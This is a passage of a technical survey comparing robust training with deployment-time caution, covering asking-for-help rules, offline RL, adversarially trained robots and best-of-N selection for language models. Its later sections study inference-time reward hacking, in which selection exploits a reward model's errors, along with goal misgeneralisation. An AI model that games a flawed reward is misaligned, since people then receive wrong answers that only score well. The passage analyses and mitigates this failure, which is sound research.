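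A small change to training solves the same problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere. But in the mazes, domain randomisation that spread the cheese over a small square around the corner was not enough. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore differs between tasks.

### A wider test of when to ask

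Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games (including CoinRun) and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench, a novice has mastered the training tasks, and an expert is competent on the test tasks, which differ from the training tasks. A rule decides at every step which of them is in control, so the novice can regain control after the expert takes over. They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 rules.

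For each step the expert controls, the benchmark subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert typically earns 10 over 50 steps, it averages 0.2 per step, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.1 for each step of help. The final score combines the results for several values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Most of the rules need a threshold, which the designer has to choose without seeing the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the test on the training tasks, with a deliberately under-trained copy of the novice in place of the novice and the real novice in place of the expert. This worked fairly well, since choosing the threshold on the test tasks instead made little difference in most environments. However, the method requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do in the test, and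 Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable copy.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Rules based on the novice's action probabilities and similar scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study.

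That comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD, because Danesh and colleagues used its default settings. Their appendix also describes a rule that hands over control when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would mean asking for help in the most familiar states. The main text describes the opposite, so the appendix may contain an error.

Rules trained directly on the test tasks did substantially better than the practical methods in ten environments, so better rules exist. In 15 of the 19 environments, trained rules given the raw observations did better than those given only the novice's internal information. The problem with the invisible coin therefore seems fairly common. An agent that trains only to do its task does not reliably learn usable information about when it will fail.

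The experts in these environments were other trained agents or scripted programs, and consulting them carried a fixed penalty. A human expert might be slower, make mistakes or be unavailable, which would make bad timing more harmful.

### Offline-trained agents on new levels

All the rules above include a check at deployment. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning has no such check, so the learned behaviour must carry over to new situations. To measure how well it does, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recorded play from 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on 100 new levels.

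One study compared imitation with conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and two methods that predict actions from a sequence of past events. Imitation did best by a clear margin when the records came from an expert, and it also did best when half the records came from a player that scored half as much. All the methods did worse than an agent that had learned by playing the games itself. On a simulated shopping website, where the agents had to follow new instructions, imitation also beat the two pessimistic methods tested.

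Pessimistic methods did much better when the agents trained and tested on a single level. With records of mixed quality from that level, these methods matched or beat imitation in most games. They lost that advantage when the records covered many levels.

These results are weaker evidence against pessimism than they may seem. The pessimistic methods also did worse than imitation on the levels they had trained on, and with the mixed records, scores dropped by about the same amount from old levels to new ones for every method. Much of the pessimistic methods' poor performance therefore came from difficulty learning from varied records. The tests also measured game score, so an agent that stopped in an unfamiliar level would do badly, even though it would count as cautious by the definition used earlier.

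Mediratta and colleagues found that all the methods performed better on new levels when the records covered more levels, up to 100,000, but adding more data without more levels did not help. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) adds further variety by learning a world model from recorded play and then training an agent inside it, concentrating on the most informative imagined scenarios. This method outperformed standard offline methods on new levels in all seven games tested, with three training runs per game. Although it starts from a fixed record, its choice of training scenarios is closer to robust training than to a penalty on uncertain actions.

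Wang et al. (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that offline methods designed to generalize to unseen environments can find near-optimal policies for them, where classical offline methods fail.

### Trusting the values more

An offline agent's own actions can also take it to unfamiliar states, even when the environment hasn't changed. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by comparing agents' actions with those of a near-optimal policy in three sets of states: recorded states used for training, recorded states held back from training, and states the agents reached by themselves.

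The agents then continued learning by interaction on six tasks. In many of these, their errors in recorded states hardly changed, while their errors in the states they reached themselves fell. The error in those states was also the best predictor of performance. The offline agents had apparently already learned about as much as they could about recorded states, and their weakness was in states outside the record.

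Pessimism mainly addresses a different problem, which is overrated actions in familiar states. Park and colleagues recommend records that cover more states, even if the recorded actions are worse. They also propose a correction at deployment that moves each action a small step in the direction in which its learned value rises:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The designer can choose the step size $\beta$ after training, and the value function stays fixed. For example, if an agent chooses a torque of 0.4, the value rises by 2 per unit of torque at that point, and $\beta = 0.05$, the agent instead applies $0.4 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.5$. This correction and a related method that keeps updating the policy in use improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested, often by a large margin.

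The correction is the opposite of pessimism at deployment, because it makes the agent rely more on its learned values in unfamiliar states. It worked in tests where the dynamics and the goal stayed the same, so the values could still guide the agent well. If a road ices over, values learned on dry roads could make the car brake harder when it should brake gently. Park and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee good actions in arbitrary new states without wider coverage or some assumption about structure.

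### Uneven pessimism

Several researchers have blamed poor generalisation on too much pessimism. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. In their test, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. During training, the arm's shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle. After training, it can be anywhere on the circle. The task is the same from every angle, so an agent that has learned this can use the same movements everywhere.

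The networks were trained on values that were deliberately too low. In one version the underestimates followed the same pattern at all four positions, and in the other they varied with the position. The table shows the average return at new positions. A return of 1 is about the best possible.

| Largest underestimate | Same pattern at every position | Pattern varies with position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
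| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Extreme pessimism did no harm when it was applied evenly. The lowest figure in the last column partly reflects a failure to learn, since the return at the training positions also dropped to 0.51. Weltevrede and colleagues support the result with a proof for infinitely wide networks. If the pessimism respects the symmetry of the task and leaves a large enough gap between the best action and the others, the agent will with high probability act optimally in the new positions, however large the underestimates. They also prove that in some tasks mild but uneven pessimism does worse than extreme but even pessimism.

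In offline learning, penalties are larger for situations with less training data, and the data rarely cover all situations evenly. If a car's data contain thousands of northbound trips but only a few eastbound ones, it will penalize the same manoeuvre more heavily when heading east. The extra penalty reflects where the designers collected data and has little to do with how dangerous the manoeuvre is.

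Training can correct this if the designer knows the symmetry. Weltevrede and colleagues trained implicit Q-learning on records from a single position of the arm. With poor-quality records, the return at new positions was 0.32. It rose to 0.61 when they added rotated copies of the data, and to 0.85 when they instead penalised the policy network for giving different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy. With expert records, the corresponding returns were 0.49, 0.94 and 0.98.

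Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be limited to tasks whose symmetries are known in advance. For example, a designer can train a self-driving car to behave the same way regardless of compass direction, which makes its caution more consistent across roads, but this does not prepare the car to drive on ice.

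## Tests on simulated robots with altered physics

Robotics researchers testing robustness change the physics more often than the task. They train an agent on a simulated robot, alter one property of the robot or its surroundings, and measure the agent's return without further training. They repeat this for changes of many sizes and plot the return against the size of the change. A flatter curve indicates a more robust agent.

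Most of these tests use a few robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah hop or run forward on one or two legs, InvertedPendulum balances a pole on a cart, and Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. The tests usually change the torso's mass, the ground's friction, the joints' damping (how strongly they resist motion) or the gear ratio (how much turning force a motor command produces). Both robust training and pessimism at deployment have methods for this kind of shift, so their results could be compared on the same graph.

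### Training against pushes

The test became standard through Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, who also introduced the best-known way of training for it. They considered it infeasible to list every way in which a simulator might differ from reality. Instead they treated errors in the physics as extra forces. Suppose a body of mass $m$ gains an extra mass $\Delta m$. Its upward acceleration $a$ under a lifting force $F$ then satisfies

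$$ma = F - mg - \Delta m\,(g + a),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The last term has the same effect as a downward push on the original body. An extra kilogram on a body at rest is equivalent to a steady push of 9.8 newtons.

An agent that can withstand any push up to some strength should also cope with many changes in mass or friction. In Pinto and colleagues' method, an adversary learns to apply forces at points the designer has chosen, such as Hopper's foot. It observes the same state as the agent and receives the negative of the agent's reward.

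The adversary learned some pushes that were not obvious. When the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling, and might run out of track. A push the other way would have done less damage, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with their method and 50 with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their return as the torso mass or friction moved away from its training value. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, they also did better for most combinations of the two. The agents had never trained with a different mass or friction, so resistance to pushes carried over to changes in the robot's physics, even on Hopper, where the adversary could push only the foot but the test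 changed the torso's mass.

Adversarial training did little or nothing to lower scores on the original robots. The best adversarially trained policy outscored the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 to 5,418), and the two were about equal on the other three tasks.

The designer still has to decide how much force the adversary can apply. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Too much force makes training unstable, and at the extreme the adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task.

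### Later training methods

Instability has remained a problem. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary can learn faster than the agent and then push too aggressively. Some later methods add stability conditions from control engineering but need extra tuning. Others let the adversary alter only the agent's own actions, which limits the damage but is less suitable for lasting changes in the dynamics. *Taming the Adversary* changes the training objective to regulate the adversary. Training against forces again helped when mass was altered, most clearly on a cart that balances two linked poles.

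Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, write that neither domain randomisation nor existing adversarial methods fully solve the problem of changed dynamics, and that blind spots in the trained adversary can make the agent unstable or too conservative. They propose a different way to approximate the worst case, which makes the trade-off between robustness and performance explicit.

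The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* separates disturbances that are present throughout training and testing from those that appear only in the test. The returns of standard algorithms on HalfCheetah fell quickly as random noise in the observations or actions grew. They fell less when the noise had also been present in training, which is the expected benefit of training under disturbance.

The benchmark's tests of robust algorithms are harder to interpret. One such algorithm did much worse on a four-legged robot when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when the lengths of its torso and foot varied. But these tests used disturbances also present in training, so they show that an agent can struggle with changes it has practised, not how it handles new ones.

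### A robot that recognises unfamiliar physics

*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combined adversarial training with a check at deployment and tested the result on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot had to walk at a commanded speed. It trained in simulation on flat, solid ground, with up to 3 kg of added load, friction from 0.05 to 4.5 times the normal value, and small variations in its motors and joints.

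The policy receives sensor readings and a code of eight numbers that describes the current physics. In simulation, one network computes this code from the true settings. A second network then learns to estimate the code from the previous third of a second of movement, because the true settings aren't available on a real robot. The estimate lets the robot adapt its gait to a heavy load or a slippery floor, as long as it was trained in similar conditions.

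Queeney and colleagues reserved the code in which all eight numbers are zero for unfamiliar physics. During part of the training, the policy receives this code while an adversary pushes the robot, so it learns a sturdy gait to go with it. At deployment, the second network produces several estimates of the code, and their spread $u$ serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The policy then receives

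$$z = w\,\hat z, \qquad w = e^{-b\,\max(u-u_0,\,0)},$$

where $\hat z$ is the average estimate. The weight $w$ is 1 when the spread is no larger than $u_0$, and falls towards 0 as the spread grows, which moves the code towards the sturdy gait. Queeney and colleagues set $u_0$ at the 90th percentile of the spread under familiar physics, and chose $b$ so that $w$ is 0.01 at the 99th percentile. If these percentiles are 1 and 2, a spread of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.1.

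The table shows how well the simulated robot followed its speed command, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderate changes included a 6 kg load and a 5° slope. Large changes included a 9 kg load, a 10° slope and a random frozen joint.

| Method | Familiar physics | Moderate change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training alone | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptation alone | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
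| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM's training without the check | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Separate sturdy and adaptive policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The last two rows come close to directly comparing caution in training with caution at deployment. Removing the deployment check lowered the score under large changes only from 0.58 to 0.55 and made no real difference elsewhere, so most of the robustness came from training. How the training was done also mattered more than the check. In GRAM, a single run can contain both ordinary and adversarial stretches. When Queeney and colleagues kept the two kinds of data separate, the score under large changes fell to 0.46.

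Under large changes, the switch scored 0.41, no better than adaptation alone, even though it could hand control to a policy trained against an adversary. Such a policy scores 0.59 when it is always in control. GRAM's uncertainty under unfamiliar physics was high only at certain moments, so that policy may have taken over too briefly or too late. An agent in CoinRun similarly asked for help only after it had passed the coin.

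Queeney and colleagues also ran 105 trials on a real Go2, which had to walk 6 metres. In four moderate scenarios, all three methods succeeded every time. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, adversarial training 8.7 and adaptation alone 9.4. The three hard scenarios were a 9 kg load, a slippery surface and a ramp leading on to foam. In these, GRAM succeeded in all 15 trials, adversarial training in 12 and adaptation alone in 2. The adversarially trained robot failed by getting stuck, because it had learned a wide, conservative gait. Three failures are too few to establish that GRAM is better than adversarial training, but the gap between either method and adaptation alone is too large to be luck.

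### Planning for the worst at every step

The planner of Herremans and colleagues, mentioned earlier, adds all of its robustness at deployment. It starts with an agent trained by model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a standard method in which the agent learns an ensemble of world models and practises inside them. Before each action, the robust version does the following:

1. It takes the trained policy's suggestion as a starting point and considers variations on the next several actions.
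2. It uses the world model to predict where each sequence of actions would lead. After every predicted step, an adversary shifts the state, within a set radius, in the direction that lowers the agent's learned value the most.
3. It cuts the prediction short if any two models in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold.
4. It adds up the predicted rewards and the learned value of the final state, and moves its plan towards the sequences that did best.

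It repeats this seven times, carries out the first action, and starts again from the state it reaches.

Calculating the shift in the second step requires only the slope of the value function. For example, if Hopper's value falls by 3 for each unit of tilt and rises by 4 for each unit of forward speed, it falls fastest when tilt increases by 0.6 for every 0.8 decrease in speed. With a radius of 0.06, the adversary adds 0.036 to the tilt and subtracts 0.048 from the speed, which lowers the value by 0.3. A plan that still works after forty such shifts has some margin for error.

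Herremans and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds on Hopper and Reacher and ran each agent 20 times in every altered environment. On Hopper they changed torso mass and friction, following Pinto and colleagues to avoid picking changes that suited their own method. On Reacher they changed damping and gear ratio. The return fell less with robust planning than without it in every case, including when two properties changed at once.

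To find out where the improvement came from, they also ran the planner without the adversary. On Reacher, planning alone made the agent considerably more robust. In most other cases it did not help, so the whole improvement came from the adversary's shifts.

The check on disagreement was just as important. Without it, the planner did worse on Reacher than the agent it started from. Both the adversary's shifts and the new actions take the simulation into states where the models are unreliable, and pessimism about the next state does not protect against the models' errors there.

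But this check cannot detect altered physics, because all the models learned from a robot with a normal torso and can share the same mistake about a heavier one. GRAM can notice the change because it compares the robot's recent movements with those it saw in training. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) instead keeps updating the world model during use, and its prediction errors under changed dynamics fell by 83% on average after 500 episodes. This is adaptation rather than pessimism, and the agent has to get through those episodes without a serious accident.

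The planner also has no guarantee. A true worst-case calculation would use values computed for an adversary that keeps interfering, but the trained agent has learned only ordinary values. With a single step of planning, the calculation matches one round of the standard robust algorithm. With more steps it no longer does, although longer planning worked better on Hopper. Herremans and colleagues argue that both kinds of value are often low in the same dangerous states, since a fall that the robot can't recover from is bad under any physics. The two may differ in other states. A fast landing could have a high ordinary value and still be disastrous on a slippery floor, and an adversary that lowers the ordinary value would have no reason to test it.

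On the fastest hardware tested, planning each decision took about 0.09 seconds for Hopper and 0.014 seconds for Reacher. The Hopper time is for 20-step plans. The main experiments used 40-step plans, which presumably took longer. A simulation can be paused during planning, but the policy on the Go2 issues a new command every 0.02 seconds.

### The same adversary in training

The same three researchers had earlier added an adversary during training, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting* (2025). That method also starts from MBPO but trains a second, pessimistic world model alongside the usual one. The second model learns to make high-value outcomes less likely while staying close to the original model's predictions, much as in RAMBO. The agent then trains in the pessimistic model. On Hopper, that model predicted a faster-spinning torso, slower joints and less forward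 speed, all of which make the robot slower or more likely to fall.

The finished agent had fewer low-return runs than an ordinary MBPO agent when two physical properties changed at once, and it was competitive with other robust methods that used more data. In some cases it did worse on the unaltered robot.

The two studies are hard to compare, even though they share a starting algorithm, a robot and a style of test. The study of robust planning includes no adversarially trained agent, and both studies present their main results as graphs of return rather than as a common score. One study's uncertainty set limits how far the predicted state can move, while the other's limits how much the probabilities of outcomes can change, so there is no obvious way to give the two adversaries equal strength. An early version of the training study, *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial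 Auxiliary Model* (2024), used three seeds instead of five and an older version of Hopper with random noise added to its actions.

Both methods beat plain MBPO, but the results do not show which beat it by more. A fair test would run both on the same altered robots, with the radius and the strength of the training adversary set so that both methods earn the same return on the unaltered robot. It could also include a robust planner on top of an adversarially trained agent, since a designer could use both.

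Bok, Mirchev and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Robust Control Through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout*, tried a related combination. Their agent is rewarded during training for varying its actions, which is known to provide some robustness against an adversary, and it plans ahead at deployment. They report excellent results in the vast majority of their tests, including some with changes more complex than a different mass or friction. They also report successful transfer to a real robot arm.

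### How unexpected is a heavier torso?

Whether a physical change counts as unanticipated depends on the training conditions as much as on the change. Queeney and colleagues showed this by retraining every method with added loads of up to 9 kg instead of 3 kg. Before the retraining, a 9 kg load was a large shift, and adversarial training handled it better than adaptation or domain randomisation. Once 9 kg was an ordinary training condition, adaptation did best and adversarial training was needlessly conservative. Training directly for a load is therefore the better choice when a designer can predict it, while adversarial training is more useful for loads that nobody predicted.

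Adversarial training and robust planning also require less foresight than listing the possible changes in advance. A heavier torso, a headwind and a worn joint can all leave the robot slightly slower or more tilted than predicted. The designer needs to anticipate how large the difference could be, but not its cause, because the planner allows for any difference within its radius.

The radius is hard to choose without some knowledge of how the physics will change. Herremans and colleagues raised it from 0.01 until the agent's performance on the normal robot collapsed. They then made the disagreement check stricter and raised the radius again, stopping when they gained no more robustness. This stopping rule suggests that they measured robustness on altered robots while still choosing the settings, which someone facing an unknown change could not do. The radius they chose for Hopper, 0.06, lies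 within the range that worked well in their tests of torso mass. Their formulas use the square of this setting as the limit on the shift, which would make the actual radius 0.0036.

Some unexpected changes do not resemble a push of any size. If Hopper's tilt sensor is off by a few degrees, the planner starts every calculation from the wrong state, and shifting the predicted states does not correct that starting state. A change in the robot's task is even less like a push. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that their robot depends on how well the training adversary represents the worst cases, and that it may fail under extreme changes.

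Like the video-game scores, these tests penalise an agent for stopping. In Queeney and colleagues' trials, a Go2 that sat down when it sensed the foam giving way would have counted as a failure, even if stopping was safest.

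## Experiments on choosing among language-model answers

Pessimism at deployment is easier to test on a language model than on a robot. A language model can write many answers to one question, and a reward model can score them all before anyone reads them. Choosing among them doesn't require predicting how a robot will move. When the question has a known answer, researchers can also check whether the choice was right.

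The usual rule for choosing an answer is best-of-N. The language model draws $N$ answers independently, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Neither model changes, so a designer can add caution to the selection step without retraining them.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, one in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer, and the rest are wrong and score lower than any correct answer. Best-of-N then succeeds when the pool contains a correct answer and no overrated one.

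| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one overrated answer | Chance that best-of-N is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 88% |
| 30 | 3% | 97% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares reward hacking to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The same bias makes untried actions look good to an offline agent.

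The paper also includes a theorem that, for every bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. This is too broad. Suppose an answer is correct only if its score falls in the lowest tenth or between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Accuracy is then 20% with one answer, 18% with two, 27% with six and 11% with twenty, so it has at least two turning points. The average true reward under best-of-N does have a single peak if the true reward rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, as it usually does in reward hacking.

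### Tuning how hard to select

When there is a single peak, a designer can search for it. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that a given answer outscores, and $r(u)$ the average true reward at that rank. The best $N$ satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

which is the point where a slightly larger pool would neither raise nor lower the true reward. For example, suppose $r(u) = u$ for the lower 95% of answers and 0 for the top 5%. The best choice is to draw four answers, which earns 0.62 on average. A single answer earns 0.45, and best-of-50 earns only 0.07.

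HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that keeps $N$ fixed and picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the answer's score. With $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and with a very large $\lambda$ the rule becomes best-of-N. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the scores misleading for the top 5%. From about 50 answers upwards, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In tests with small reward models trained on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong, tuning reached the peak in true reward and avoided the decline that follows. When a reward model's scores always pointed the wrong way, the best setting was to ignore them.

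The designer does this calibration once, before deployment, on questions with known true scores. If users later ask a different kind of question, the chosen setting may give the reward model's scores far too much weight, and the method includes no check for that.

### Staying close to the base model

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how well any selection rule could do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on two quantities. The reward error $\varepsilon$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model's scores on answers from the base model, which is the language model without any selection. The coverage $C$ is how many times more likely a better policy is than the base model to give an answer, averaged over the better policy's answers. If one in 16 of the base model's answers is correct, a policy that samples only from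 the correct ones has $C = 16$.

For any selection rule and any coverage limit of at least 16 that the base model allows, they prove that there is a case in which the rule falls short of the better policy by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the worst-case shortfall is 0.05 when $C = 16$ and 0.125 when $C = 100$. Drawing more answers cannot remove this shortfall, although it may be smaller for a particular reward model.

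Best-of-N can do considerably worse. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term falls as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because a larger pool exposes the rule to more of the reward model's mistakes. For $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 0.29 with 16 answers, 0.14 with 86 and 0.32 with 1,000. Even with the best $N$, reducing the reward model's errors 1,000-fold reduces the bound only 100-fold. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot improve on this rate in general.

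The problem is that $N$ controls both how widely the rule searches and how hard it selects. Their own method separates the two with a caution setting $\beta$:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight $w = \max(0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta)$, with the cut-off $\lambda$ set so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of $N$ answers one by one and accept each with probability $w/M$, where $M$ is the largest weight an answer could have.
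4. Return the first answer accepted.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 out of a maximum of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, only the last answer has a positive weight, so the method chooses it, as best-of-4 would. With $\beta = 0.2$, the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9, so even the worst answer can be chosen.

The proof that more samples do no harm has three parts. First, the weights describe a target distribution that depends on $\beta$ but not on $N$. Under any policy, the reward model's average error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of that policy's coverage, so a policy with a coverage of 16 suffers at most four times the ordinary error. The weights keep the target's own coverage low, which limits its shortfall, up to constants, to

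$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Huang and colleagues show that a cut-off estimated from enough answers is accurate enough to preserve this limit. The target makes no answer more than roughly $1/\beta$ times as likely as the base model does, much like a quantilizer's cap, so somewhat more than $1/\beta$ draws are almost always enough for the method to accept an answer. Further draws only bring the result closer to the same target, whereas in best-of-N they change the target.

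Accuracy can fall as $N$ grows if it starts above the level the proof guarantees, but it can't fall below that level. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes the guarantee match the lower bound up to a constant, but a designer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C = 16$, this gives $\beta = 0.0125$. If a new kind of question raises the reward error to 0.2 and $\beta$ stays the same, the last term alone becomes 3.2, which is too large for the guarantee to rule out any result when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

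Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with their own method using the small language model Phi-3-Mini, three sets of questions, four reward models and $N = 8{,}192$. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Their method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of question set and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured their method, because they picked the best $\beta$ for it but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N. They suspect that right-or-wrong questions understate their method's benefit, because best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is already close to optimal for these.

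### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Limits on distance from the base model treat all departures alike, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks. Their method reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an exploring agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly. It works as follows:

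1. Before deployment, the language model answers the GSM8K training questions. A small network learns to predict the internal features that the reward model computes from these answers. Nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong.
2. At deployment, the small network makes the same prediction for each new answer. Its squared error $u$ measures unfamiliarity.
3. The method puts scores and errors on a common scale and returns the answer with the highest value of $\hat r - \lambda u$.

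Designers could also measure uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models or apply similar penalties while training the language model, but this method needs only one reward model and leaves the language model unchanged.

For one question, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

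Yu and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with pools of up to 512 answers. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy across all pool sizes, followed by accuracy at $N = 512$.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
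|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the late decline on all three sets. In these figures, accuracy on GSM8K falls slightly from its peak, although Yu and colleagues write that it rose with every increase in $N$.

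Accuracy depended on which features the small network learned to predict. When it predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method at the same penalty weight. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower accuracy, because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. As with ensembles, better training can make a network worse at detecting unfamiliar answers.

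### How much comes from ignoring the scorer

On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the penalty to the reward model's score recovered 9.3 percentage points at $N = 512$, and dropping the score to use the penalty alone recovered another 11.1. Most of the benefit in this unfamiliar domain therefore came from dropping the score. Even on GSM8K, using the score with the penalty gained only 0.8 points over the penalty alone.

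Used alone, the penalty selects the answer that looks most like the base model's ordinary answers to school maths problems. It contains no estimate of value, so it is not a lower bound on value. Selecting answers this way was still better than picking at random. All the methods give the same answer when $N = 1$, so the reward model's peak of 17.3% implies that a single random answer was right at most about 17% of the time.

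Part of the improvement may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues explain that many answers to easier problems contain the right result but don't present it in the required form, and that the penalty filters these out. Their example of the long answer fits this. If the same thing happened on BIG-Bench Hard, some of the 22.1% comes from selecting answers with a familiar layout rather than from better identifying which answers are true.

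The best weight for the penalty also depended on the domain. On GSM8K, a mixture that gave the penalty 60% to 80% of the weight worked best, while on BIG-Bench Hard, giving the penalty all the weight worked better. A designer who doesn't expect the domain to change has no reason to adjust the weight in time.

Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that the reward model is wrong only about features that never vary in familiar answers, so its errors appear only on unfamiliar ones. If the reward model instead overrates a familiar kind of answer, such as one with a common arithmetic slip in the usual layout, the penalty does not correct the error.

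### When pessimism costs too much

Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-N more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block also co-wrote the two studies above. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model, and measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers wrongly. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while Huang and colleagues' method can do arbitrarily worse. They also report that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed that method in practice.

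Best-of-N still leads to reward hacking when $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ answers and returning one at random from the top $N/M$, which is a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. With $M = 20$ and 1,000 answers, it picks from the best 50. By the reward model's own ranking, such an answer beats a random one about 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000. If the reward model misranks 1% of pairs, the reward-hacking term in their bound stays near 0.2, ignoring constants, however many answers are drawn. For best-of-N, this term exceeds 1 at about 22 answers, and the bound then gives no guarantee. The designer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block offer proofs but no experiments.

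Their result depends on using win rate, which doesn't measure the size of a loss. A rule that returns a slightly better answer 99 times in 100 and a ruinous one the other time has a win rate of 99%. Such a rule may be acceptable for a chatbot's poems but not for medical advice. Average true reward, the measure Huang and colleagues use, also depends on how bad the hundredth answer is.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of pessimism varies from one prompt to the next. When high scores are rare, they favour strict selection, since a timid rule will seldom pick the few outstanding answers. When many answers score near the maximum, they favour pessimism, because strict selection then mostly exploits errors in the scores. Their method estimates from the top scores which situation it faces, and sets a parameter $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. Each answer gets the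 weight

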